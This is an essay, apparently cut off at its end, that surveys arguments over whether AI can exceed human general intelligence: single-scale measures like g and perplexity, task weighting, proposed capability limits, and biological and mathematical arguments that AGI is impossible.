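In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue against a single scale on the grounds that humans are specialists, who mistake themselves for generalists because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing. Survival never required chess, which is hard for people and easy for computers. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but ordinary programs play much better, so in their view he is good at chess only compared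 with other humans, who are bad at it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning method does better than any other, so a method can only gain on some problems by losing on others. They also argue that if a system spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks, it has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and argue that the same AI shouldn't be used to fold laundry.

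One proposal is to give up AGI as a goal and aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. It would be measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

The theorem proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues need. "Every possible problem" includes endless problems with no pattern, and a method can do badly on those while doing well at physics, law and plumbing, which have patterns and share some of them. The theorem rules out a system that is good at everything, but hardly anyone means that by AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a single model can route different queries to different specialised parts, and such a model is general when judged by its outputs.

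Their own measure also depends on how tasks are weighted. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and carpentry in a year, while another needs a month for each. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each trade counts, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are important.

Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, is a pioneer of modern neural networks who doubts that present methods can produce human-like intelligence. He had already argued publicly that human intelligence is not general. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis replied on X, with Elon Musk's agreement, that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, the kind that the Legg–Hutter score measures. Hassabis wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general", meaning that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time,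 memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and would be irrelevant even if true. Real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Each side has chosen a meaning of "general" that makes it right. No finite system could be general in LeCun's sense, while the opposing sense assumes unlimited time and memory, which removes most of the limits that make one mind more capable than another. A standard between these extremes is more useful. By that standard, people are far more general than a chess program, because they learn to read, fly aircraft and do calculus, none of which evolution prepared them for. And if Carlsen is bad at chess because machines play so much better, then humans are a low standard, which does not support the view that machines can't surpass them.

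### The g factor

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children's minds change quickly, which makes them fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners. Gopnik thinks machines face similar trade-offs.

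The main evidence for a single scale comes from mental testing. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called *g*. They estimate *g* by giving many people many different tests and calculating which weighted combination of the scores best captures how the scores vary together. The weights come from the data, which partly answers the objection that they are arbitrary.

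*g* doesn't refute Gopnik, though, because it describes differences between people, and her trade-off is between stages of one person's life. Young children can be worse planners than adults even if the children who learn words fastest also tend to be the best at puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan raises another objection in the same article, that IQ tests capture what a culture currently values and teaches. Many teenagers now pass calculus, which would have been out of the question for people a few hundred years ago, but they aren't necessarily more intelligent than those people were.

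The more serious limit for AI is that abilities that go together in people need not go together in anything else. A child who multiplies large numbers in her head is probably good at other subjects too, but a calculator can multiply them without being able to do anything besides calculate.

Researchers have looked for a counterpart of *g* among AI models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests a way of forecasting what AI agents will be able to do that first predicts a model's principal component, the combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. The research group Epoch AI publishes a single capability score for each model, using a technique from the design of school and psychological tests. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the technique puts the ability of each model and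 the difficulty of each benchmark on a common scale, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models took different tests.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an index score of about 154, with a likely range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range accounts for measurement error but not for disagreement about which benchmarks the index should include. Such scores are useful partly because today's leading models resemble one another and developers tend to improve many of their abilities at once. The abilities of a very different kind of AI might not improve together, which would make a single score less useful.

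### When the weights matter

The numbers below are made up. They show how two systems with different strengths might score out of 100.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Programming | 90 | 65 |
| Finding objects in a cluttered room | 40 | 80 |
| Working out what a person wants | 45 | 85 |

With equal weights, A averages 67.5 and B averages 72.5, so B looks more intelligent. If the four tasks instead count for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, A scores 77.5 and B scores 68. A software company and a nursing home could each defend its own choice of weights, and no fact about the two systems would show which choice is right.

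Majumdar (2026) proves this formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a scoring method, a budget of resources such as time and memory, and a probability distribution over the tasks. The distribution specifies how often each task comes up, so it serves as the weights. Suppose a system does better at one task than another, and the pass mark lies between its two scores. The system is then an AGI under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second. Majumdar concludes that "this system is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

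Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can cost a system its AGI status, but the proof does not establish this in general. The claim holds only for a system that already fails as many tasks as the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5 per cent of its tasks, and it fails 1 per cent. Replacing 2 per cent of the mix with a task that it always fails raises its failure rate only to about 3 per cent. It loses its status once the replacement passes roughly 4 per cent.

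Another of the paper's theorems supports the other side. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average score under any distribution equals its score on its worst task. A system that passes every task therefore passes under every distribution. Majumdar objects that no system could pass every task on a sufficiently broad list, because some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. But people can't solve all of those problems either, so those problems don't prevent us from comparing machines with people.

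The same reasoning works for comparing two systems. Here B faces a new system, C.

| Task | System B | System C | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 97 | 37 |
| Programming | 65 | 92 | 27 |
| Finding objects in a cluttered room | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Working out what a person wants | 85 | 88 | 3 |

Let $w_i$ be the weight of task $i$, with no weight below zero and all four adding up to 1, and let $b_i$ and $c_i$ be the scores of B and C. Then

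$$\sum_i w_i c_i - \sum_i w_i b_i = \sum_i w_i (c_i - b_i) \ge 2.$$

The difference between the two totals is an average of C's leads, so it can't be smaller than the smallest lead. C therefore wins by at least 2 points whatever the weights.

A critic could add a fifth task on which B beats C by 70 to 60. If the original four tasks split the remaining weight equally, B overtakes C only when the new task has more than about 63 per cent of the weight. To rank B above C this way, the critic would have to hold that a single task makes up nearly two-thirds of intelligence.

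So the linear model can be false while "more intelligent" still has a clear meaning in some comparisons. A and B have no definite order, but C is ahead of both. The claim that AI will surpass human intelligence can mean that some system will be ahead of people as C is ahead of B, which doesn't require an agreed scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that if someone divides tasks finely enough, people will always win at a few. That is why definitions of superintelligence require superiority only in "virtually all" domains. Choosing how to weight tasks is a much bigger problem for the claim that AI has *equalled* people, because a system that is ahead on some tasks and behind on others equals them only under particular weights.

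### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that society limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit needs a measure, so the choice of a single number became a practical matter. They favoured perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

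Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text. If a model always gives a probability of one quarter to the piece of text that comes next, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss, and lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argued that modern AI techniques mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from one process, pretraining. If so, a single number might track it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures: a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

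Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but objected that it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures from Kaplan's article comparing the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of overall capability.

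| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first on loss and third on capability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models capable.

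Developers can also change a model's perplexity without changing its ability. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly, so it could stay within a perplexity limit.

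The comparison with IQ is also misleading, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, while perplexity has no human level built in. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured the perplexity of 13 models on its own computer code. Even if someone measured how well programmers predict that code, the result would be little help in judging how far a model exceeds people at medicine or persuasion.

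Different measures also give different rates of progress. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did before. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, when loss was still falling at its earlier, slower rate. Neither figure measures how fast intelligence is growing, because a one-point change on one scale doesn't correspond to a fixed change on the other.

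Perplexity still ranks models sensibly when the gaps are large. Few people would dispute that GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5, or that the model that produced the mathematical results was more capable than either. But perplexity fails on gaps as small as the one between GPT-4.5 and o3, and a limit has to work for models just above and just below it. Pachocki anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would track several things separately, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. With a separate limit on each, developers would not have to agree on how to weigh them against each other.

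## The view that only living things can be generally intelligent

Some biologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists think AI can't exceed people, at least while it consists of algorithms running on computers, because general intelligence depends on being alive. In their view, only living things have goals of their own, and something without its own goals can't tell what matters in a situation until someone has turned it into a definite problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that AI can exceed people, though they disagree about how to measure such AI.

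Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They start from the kind of world organisms live in and conclude that no algorithm can fully capture what even a bacterium does.

### Large worlds and small worlds

Jaeger and colleagues use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has fixed in advance what exists, which moves are possible and what counts as success. A parent looking for a lost child in a street market is in a large world. Faces, music, the gaps between stalls, the time of day and the child's love of dogs might all matter, though most won't, and nobody could list everything that might.

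Before searching, the parent has to pick out what matters, which turns a vague emergency into a definite problem, such as checking the stalls that have animals. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and they think every organism does it constantly.

Rules of thumb, such as "look where there are animals", wouldn't give an algorithm the same ability, because each rule works only in the right kind of situation, and recognising that situation already takes a judgement about which features matter. A second program could make that judgement by searching through possible features, but it would need a third program to limit which features it searches, and so on without end. A general definition of relevance wouldn't help either, because the things that matter in different situations have no property in common. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that an algorithm always works inside a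 frame that somebody else supplied.

The same regress would trap organisms too, unless something stops it. For Jaeger and colleagues, what stops it is having goals.

### Why goals need a body that can die

What matters in a situation depends on what one wants from it. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an object or place offers to a particular creature. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

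Jaeger and colleagues trace goals back to the way a cell makes itself. A cell's enzymes speed up the reactions that build its parts, including the enzymes themselves. They also help build the membrane, which controls what gets in and out and so keeps conditions inside right for the enzymes to work. Each part exists only because the others do, and if the cycle stops, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, without a designer deciding which. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wax and wick.

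A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison without being aware of it. It inherited the habit from ancestors that survived. Jaeger and colleagues still count it as a simple agent that acts for its own sake, whereas a computer program carries out a purpose that someone gave it and loses nothing if it fails.

Goals, actions and affordances keep changing one another. Suppose someone climbs a tree to pick fruit and sees a river from the top. The river offers fish, so the climber now wants to fish, and a branch that was only something to hold on to becomes a possible rod. Jaeger and colleagues argue that goals, actions and affordances define one another, and that new possibilities come into existence only as the organism acts. An algorithm needs possibilities that someone could in principle specify beforehand, so they conclude that no algorithm can capture the whole process.

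They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Their argument is also about incompleteness, so they accept that an algorithm can mimic parts of relevance realization. Yet they also make the much stronger claim that the hope of purely algorithmic systems that think and act like human beings is a "pipe dream".

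### The uses of an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, had already made a similar argument about everyday objects. People use a screwdriver to tighten screws, but also to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape off putty. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, weigh down paper or crack coconuts. Nobody can list every use, because new ones appear as people's goals and circumstances change. Knowing one use also doesn't let anyone deduce the next. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli extend the point to living cells, where the same protein might absorb light, speed up a reaction or carry a load.

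Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can find only what follows from the categories already built into it. They compare this limit to Lego. A fixed set of brick types allows a vast number of combinations, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can make joints and shapes that the bricks alone don't allow.

Their most concrete case is a robot that has to open a coconut, and whose only tool is an engine block it is using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register something hard and sharp. But it has no way to distinguish this useful discovery from a useless one, such as that it can push the block to the left. If the task takes several useful discoveries in a row, the robot can't tell that it is getting closer. Roli and colleagues think it could succeed only by luck, unless its programmers had built in the knowledge it needed.

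They conclude that AGI is impossible "within the current algorithmic frame of AI research". They leave open whether engineers could build it some other way, for example out of living cells.

### Dreyfus, enactivism and the body

Roli and colleagues credit the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus with identifying the underlying difficulty in 1965. AI programs then worked from facts and rules that programmers had written down. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write down everyday know-how this way, because every rule needs further knowledge about when to apply it. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower technical version, the frame problem. A programmer who describes the world in logic has to specify what each action changes and, somehow, everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later widened the frame problem into the general problem of telling what is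 relevant.

The biological half of the argument comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as systems that produce themselves. Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch built on this in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Their approach, enactivism, holds that a creature brings a meaningful world into being by acting with its body, rather than forming a picture of a ready-made world. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge the connection, but they reject Maturana's view that every organism thinks. They say a bacterium can fail to find food but is too simple to have a mistaken idea of the world.

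In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists having a body as one of 23 separate requirements for general intelligence, along with others such as causal reasoning, forming one's own goals and taking part in a culture that accumulates knowledge. Bakshi draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract ideas out of physical experience. For example, people think of understanding as grasping and of "more" as "up". Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients had lost access to signals from their bodies and made systematically poor decisions, even though they could still reason logically.

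Developers now train some robots on language, images and movement together. Bakshi considers this a real advance but thinks the robots learn in the wrong order. They learn what a cup is mostly from text and pictures on the internet and practise handling cups afterwards, whereas a child handles cups long before talking about them.

This evidence concerns how humans acquire concepts, and it doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring them. Damasio's patients had brains that had always relied on bodily signals, so losing those signals was bound to impair their decisions. A system that never relied on them might make decisions in another way. Bakshi concedes that the strong claim, that nothing without a body can be generally intelligent, "goes beyond the available evidence", and defends only the weaker claim that a body supplies something that training on language can't.

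Bakshi also infers that no single advance can produce AGI, because the 23 requirements are distinct and none reduces to another. This doesn't follow, because one advance could help meet several distinct requirements, just as learning to dance improves both strength and balance.

### Whether a circular process is beyond computation

Things that define one another are not beyond a computer for that reason alone. Take two numbers, each defined by the other:

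$$x = \frac{y}{2} + 1, \qquad y = \frac{x}{2} + 1$$

Although each number depends on the other, a computer can find both by starting them at 0 and applying the two rules repeatedly. Both numbers become 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2, which satisfies both equations.

Jaeger and colleagues would reply that someone fixed the rules of this example beforehand, whereas a cell's parts build one another. That is a fair distinction, but it means their argument depends on their other claim, that nobody can specify an organism's possibilities in advance, rather than on circularity.

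Theoretical biologists have argued over this for decades. Robert Rosen described life as a circular organisation in which every part that makes something is itself made inside the system, and argued that no computer model could capture it completely. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed how to program Rosen's diagram. Roli and colleagues accept that result but say Rosen's main point still stands, because some behaviours of organisms will always fall outside any given model.

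Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, are less willing to accept it. They object that Mossio's definition of computation allows a program to run for ever. If every computation has to end, they argue, the model runs into the halting problem, which is that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. This is a weak defence. Programs that run until someone switches them off, such as web servers, are ordinary. The halting problem limits what anyone can predict about programs in general, but it doesn't stop a computer from running a particular one.

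Rubin and colleagues are more helpful when they separate three things that people mean by calling life "non-computable".

| What "non-computable" might mean | Would it limit what AI can do? |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can produce the organism's behaviour | Yes, if the behaviour is part of general intelligence |
| No finite set of axioms can describe the organism completely | Not by itself, since a computer might still simulate it |
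| A computer model can predict the organism but can't explain its agency or the meaning things have for it | No |

The right-hand column is an inference from their distinctions. They attribute the claims about behaviour and axioms to Rosen, and the claim about explanation mainly to Maturana, Varela and the enactivists. They call life non-computable themselves, but say they don't mean that it can't be simulated. A reader could accept all of this recent statement of the position and still expect AI to match people.

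The comparison with Gödel has the same weakness. Mathematicians went on using arithmetic after his proof, and Roli and colleagues remark that the statements it affects are exceedingly rare in practice. If the behaviours that algorithms can't produce are equally rare, an AI could lack all of them and still equal people at nearly everything.

### Whether learning keeps AI in its designers' world

Dreyfus's criticism applied to programs with handwritten rules. Today's models learn from data, and nobody gives them a list of what the world contains. Roli and colleagues answer that the designers still choose the data and the measure of success, and so determine what the model's world contains even without listing it.

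But designers can choose a model's data without knowing what is in it. Roli and colleagues themselves say that to work out the coconut trick, an algorithm would need to know that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. People write down this kind of common knowledge all the time, so a model can learn it in pretraining without any designer thinking of coconuts. A use that one system could reach only by luck may therefore be an easy inference for another that knows more.

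A language model can produce only strings of symbols from a fixed set, but every novel is also such a string. Someone in 1800 could have said exactly which strings of English letters were possible and still have known almost nothing about what people would go on to write. Similarly, nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance, but anyone who thinks of a new one can describe it in a sentence, and that sentence is among the strings a model can produce. Whether the model would think of that use depends on its ability, which the fixed set of symbols doesn't determine.

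Roli and colleagues also say that nothing an AI agent does comes from the history of its own internal organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's weights are exactly such a history, and that the phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory". The commenter is right about memory, but Roli and colleagues mean a system that keeps rebuilding itself, and a model whose weights stay fixed while it works doesn't do that.

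The robotics review *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* takes the opposite view of how creatures find new uses for things. It starts from the premise that people can imagine what an object is good for without ever having used it that way, and that a brain must be able to compute such insights from its memories. The review proposes a design for a robot that would learn to do the same by handling objects. The proposal doesn't show that such a robot would work, but it offers a mechanism where Roli and colleagues think there can't be one.

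Roli and colleagues also chose mathematics as an example of what algorithms can't do. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and they say such insights are not algorithmic. OpenAI has since reported groundbreaking mathematical results from one of its models. A defender could say the model got there without insight, but that would mean insight isn't necessary for the work that was supposed to require it.

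Even the bacterium is a problem for the argument. According to Jaeger and colleagues, trial and error over countless generations settled which chemicals a bacterium responds to, and they call the result relevance realization. Training also settles by trial and error which parts of a long document affect a model's answer, so both systems can pick out the right things. Jaeger and colleagues can reply that the chemicals matter *to the bacterium*, while the document doesn't matter to the model, but that reply is about who benefits from this ability.

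### Artificial evolution and robots with needs

Engineers might try to get around the argument by letting artificial creatures evolve. Researchers have done this in computer simulations such as Tierra and Avida, where small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of Avida's programs evolved into parasites and predators. Roli and colleagues point out that such simulations tend to stop growing more complex after a while. A creature in Avida can exploit a "new" food source only because the programmers had set it up as a possible food source.

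That explanation is plausible for simulations, because their programmers write the whole world. It is less convincing for a robot in a kitchen or a forest, where the programmers supply only the robot. Roli and colleagues answer that the robot's control program still has fixed categories.

A robot might also have needs, since it could run out of power, wear out or be damaged in a fall. Jaeger and colleagues write that a system has no reason to act if it can't perish or at least suffer damage, and this robot can do both. But they also require the system to make itself, which no robot yet does. Rubin and colleagues apply the same standard to language-model agents with tools and lasting memory. They regard these agents as engineered approximations of life's circular organisation, because the agents don't produce the computers, energy and training they depend on.

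But suppose a colony of robots mined its own metals, generated its own power, and made its own chips and replacement robots. Each robot would run on ordinary software, but the colony as a whole would have to maintain itself to survive.

If the colony would have goals of its own, then software can be part of a system with real goals, and the limit applies only to machines that people maintain. If it would not, self-maintenance is not enough to produce goals, and Jaeger and colleagues have to say what else living things have. Neither answer establishes a permanent barrier between machines and general intelligence. Roli and colleagues do have a practical reason for not building an AGI that chooses its own goals, because it might be impossible to control.

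### Whether competence needs goals of one's own

Relevance always depends on some goal, as Jaeger and colleagues say, but the goal can be someone else's. A locksmith who opens a stranger's front door pays attention to the lock and ignores the wallpaper because the customer wants to get in. The locksmith may not care about the house at all.

They could answer that the locksmith has goals too, such as earning a living, and learned what locks are for by growing up in a human body. That may well be how people become able to take on other people's goals, but they would still have to show that there is no other way. Having goals is not enough for general intelligence, since on this account a bacterium has goals and is not generally intelligent.

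Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Roli and colleagues use the psychologist Herbert Roitblat's list of the marks of general intelligence, which includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. A system that only pursues assigned goals fails that test, however able it is. DeepMind's levels of AGI, by contrast, treat autonomy separately from ability. In *Varieties of agency*, Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp (2025) describe a similar divide among philosophers over whether the right internal organisation or the right behaviour makes something an agent. Wong, a contributor to the collection they introduce, thinks both are needed and warns against assumptions that rule out AI agents from the start.

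Jaeger's case is strongest as an account of agency. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), he argues that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents", and a program that loses nothing by failing does seem different from an animal looking for food. This difference could limit an AI's abilities, because people often notice problems nobody asked them to solve when those problems get in the way of something they care about. An AI that cares about nothing might solve the problems people give it and never notice any others.

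### Failures that would support the view

In an essay quoted in P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, Jaeger writes that algorithms can't turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones, so living beings "will always have to frame their problems for them". Researchers could test this by putting an AI in an unfamiliar workplace with only a vague instruction, such as to make the place run better. Judges who didn't know whether each proposal came from a person or the AI would then decide whether it identified an important problem that nobody had mentioned. If Jaeger is right, the AI would fail unless a person had already framed the problem for it.

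The coconut robot suggests a second test. The engine block would no longer work well, because a model could have read about it in the papers by Roli and his colleagues. Testers would need newly made objects and a task that takes several discoveries, none of which follows from the others. If a robot had a one-in-ten chance of stumbling on each of three discoveries, it would make all three in about one run in a thousand. Roli and his colleagues expect roughly this kind of result from any algorithm. They expect people to do far better, and even Caledonian crows, which solve puzzles in several steps with improvised tools. A robot that solved half of these tasks within a few attempts would be strong evidence against their view.

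Success like GPT-6 Astra's at unfamiliar puzzle games is weaker evidence, because a game is still a small world with rules and a way to win. It shows only that a model can succeed without being told the rules first.

Roli and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency by observation. They reply that their account explains more about organisms, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves, than an algorithmic account does. That is a reason to prefer their account in biology. But if an AI framed its own problems and improvised with unfamiliar objects as well as people do, it would be just as capable even if we called this mimicry.

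## Mathematical arguments that AGI cannot be built

Tests like these can only show what particular machines do. Several researchers claim to have proved mathematically that AGI is impossible, and such a proof would also cover machines that nobody has built yet.

### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument from their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition 2025). They argue that a computer can only run algorithms, and that an algorithm carries out a mathematical model. If nobody can produce an adequate model of something, no amount of computing power will reproduce its behaviour. They think nobody can produce an adequate model of human intelligence.

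Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, such as organisms. A complex system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, and even the set of states it can be in isn't fixed. Mathematics can model it only partly and for limited purposes. They argue that people's most important abilities, such as holding a conversation, need the whole of such a system, so no program can reproduce these abilities.

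The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time along one history equals its average over many parallel histories. Someone who rolls a die for years will average about 3.5, and so will a large crowd in which everyone rolls once. For a quantity $X$ that takes the values $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$ at successive moments, the condition is

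$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_T}{T} = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of $X$ along one infinitely long history, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ or if the left side does not converge.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run each player loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). A player who starts with $100 and wins exactly half of 100 rounds ends up with about 52 cents. The average over all possible outcomes after 100 rounds is about $13,150, because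 a few very lucky players win enormous sums.

Machine learning also relies on an average. Training adjusts a model $f$ to reduce its average error on $n$ examples,

$$\frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct output and $\ell$ measures the error. Developers want this to be a good estimate of the model's average error on everything it will meet later. The usual statistical guarantees hold only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the world will always produce cases that the training distribution doesn't cover. A low error in training then guarantees nothing about how the model will do in use.

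This treats non-ergodicity as the same thing as distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a system encounters later. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet its odds never change, and anyone who has watched a few hundred tosses can estimate the chances for every later player. Landgrebe and Smith say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. That may be right, but then the argument depends on complexity, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't support it.

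Distribution shift is a real problem, but a system can do well without a statistical guarantee. Someone who learned to drive in Leeds has no such guarantee of driving well in Lisbon, but the roads are similar enough. How well a model copes with new situations depends on what they have in common with old ones, and only experiments can show that. Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction, that machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (tokens are the pieces into which a model divides text). Almost every long message a user types is such a sequence, and so is any proof that an AI was the first to find. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high benchmark scores largely to test questions leaking into the training data, but that wouldn't explain success with new messages or new proofs.

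### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, a conjecture known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Ordinary computers can't strictly do this for quantum systems. If the conjecture is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

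Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't answer that the mind is non-physical. They correctly point out that nobody has proved the principle, but the lack of a proof doesn't make AGI impossible. Their main answer is that a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state. For a brain, someone would have to describe roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them. They claim only that nobody can find all this out, not that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable if someone did.

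This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain particle by particle, but AGI doesn't require such a copy. A cup of coffee or a night's sleep rearranges an enormous number of particles in the brain, and people stay intelligent, so most of that detail can't be essential to intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible history of a brain, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. But a living brain also has only one history and can't predict everything around it, so a simulation with the same limits would be as capable as the person.

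### Whether anyone needs a perfect model

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, responded to the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes an "epistemic" cannot, meaning that nobody currently knows how to do something, from a "logical" cannot, meaning that nobody ever could. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem establishes a logical cannot, because it derives a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith show at most that known kinds of mathematics can't fully model complex systems. To rule out new kinds, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport suggests that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus,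 physicists might have been just as pessimistic.

Rapaport also asks why the model would have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are far less reliable than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people would be good enough. Every model leaves things out, including people's mental models. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that people can't reach the moon because only a ladder could get them there and no ladder is long enough. He shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved AGI impossible, but he doesn't show that someone could build it.

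In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith weaken the argument further by conceding that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. Coping doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a house warm through weather that nobody could have forecast a month earlier, because it responds to the temperature as it changes.

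Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer can only run mathematical models, whereas a brain isn't limited in this way. But a computer's program doesn't have to contain a model of everything it will meet, and its builders don't have to understand the brain first. Developers have trained models to write fluent English without a complete theory of English or its speakers. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nothing trained this way could respond to new situations as well as a brain does. They can't show that from non-ergodicity, because a child also learns from a limited stretch of the past and then has to live in a different future.

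### Whether learning would take too long

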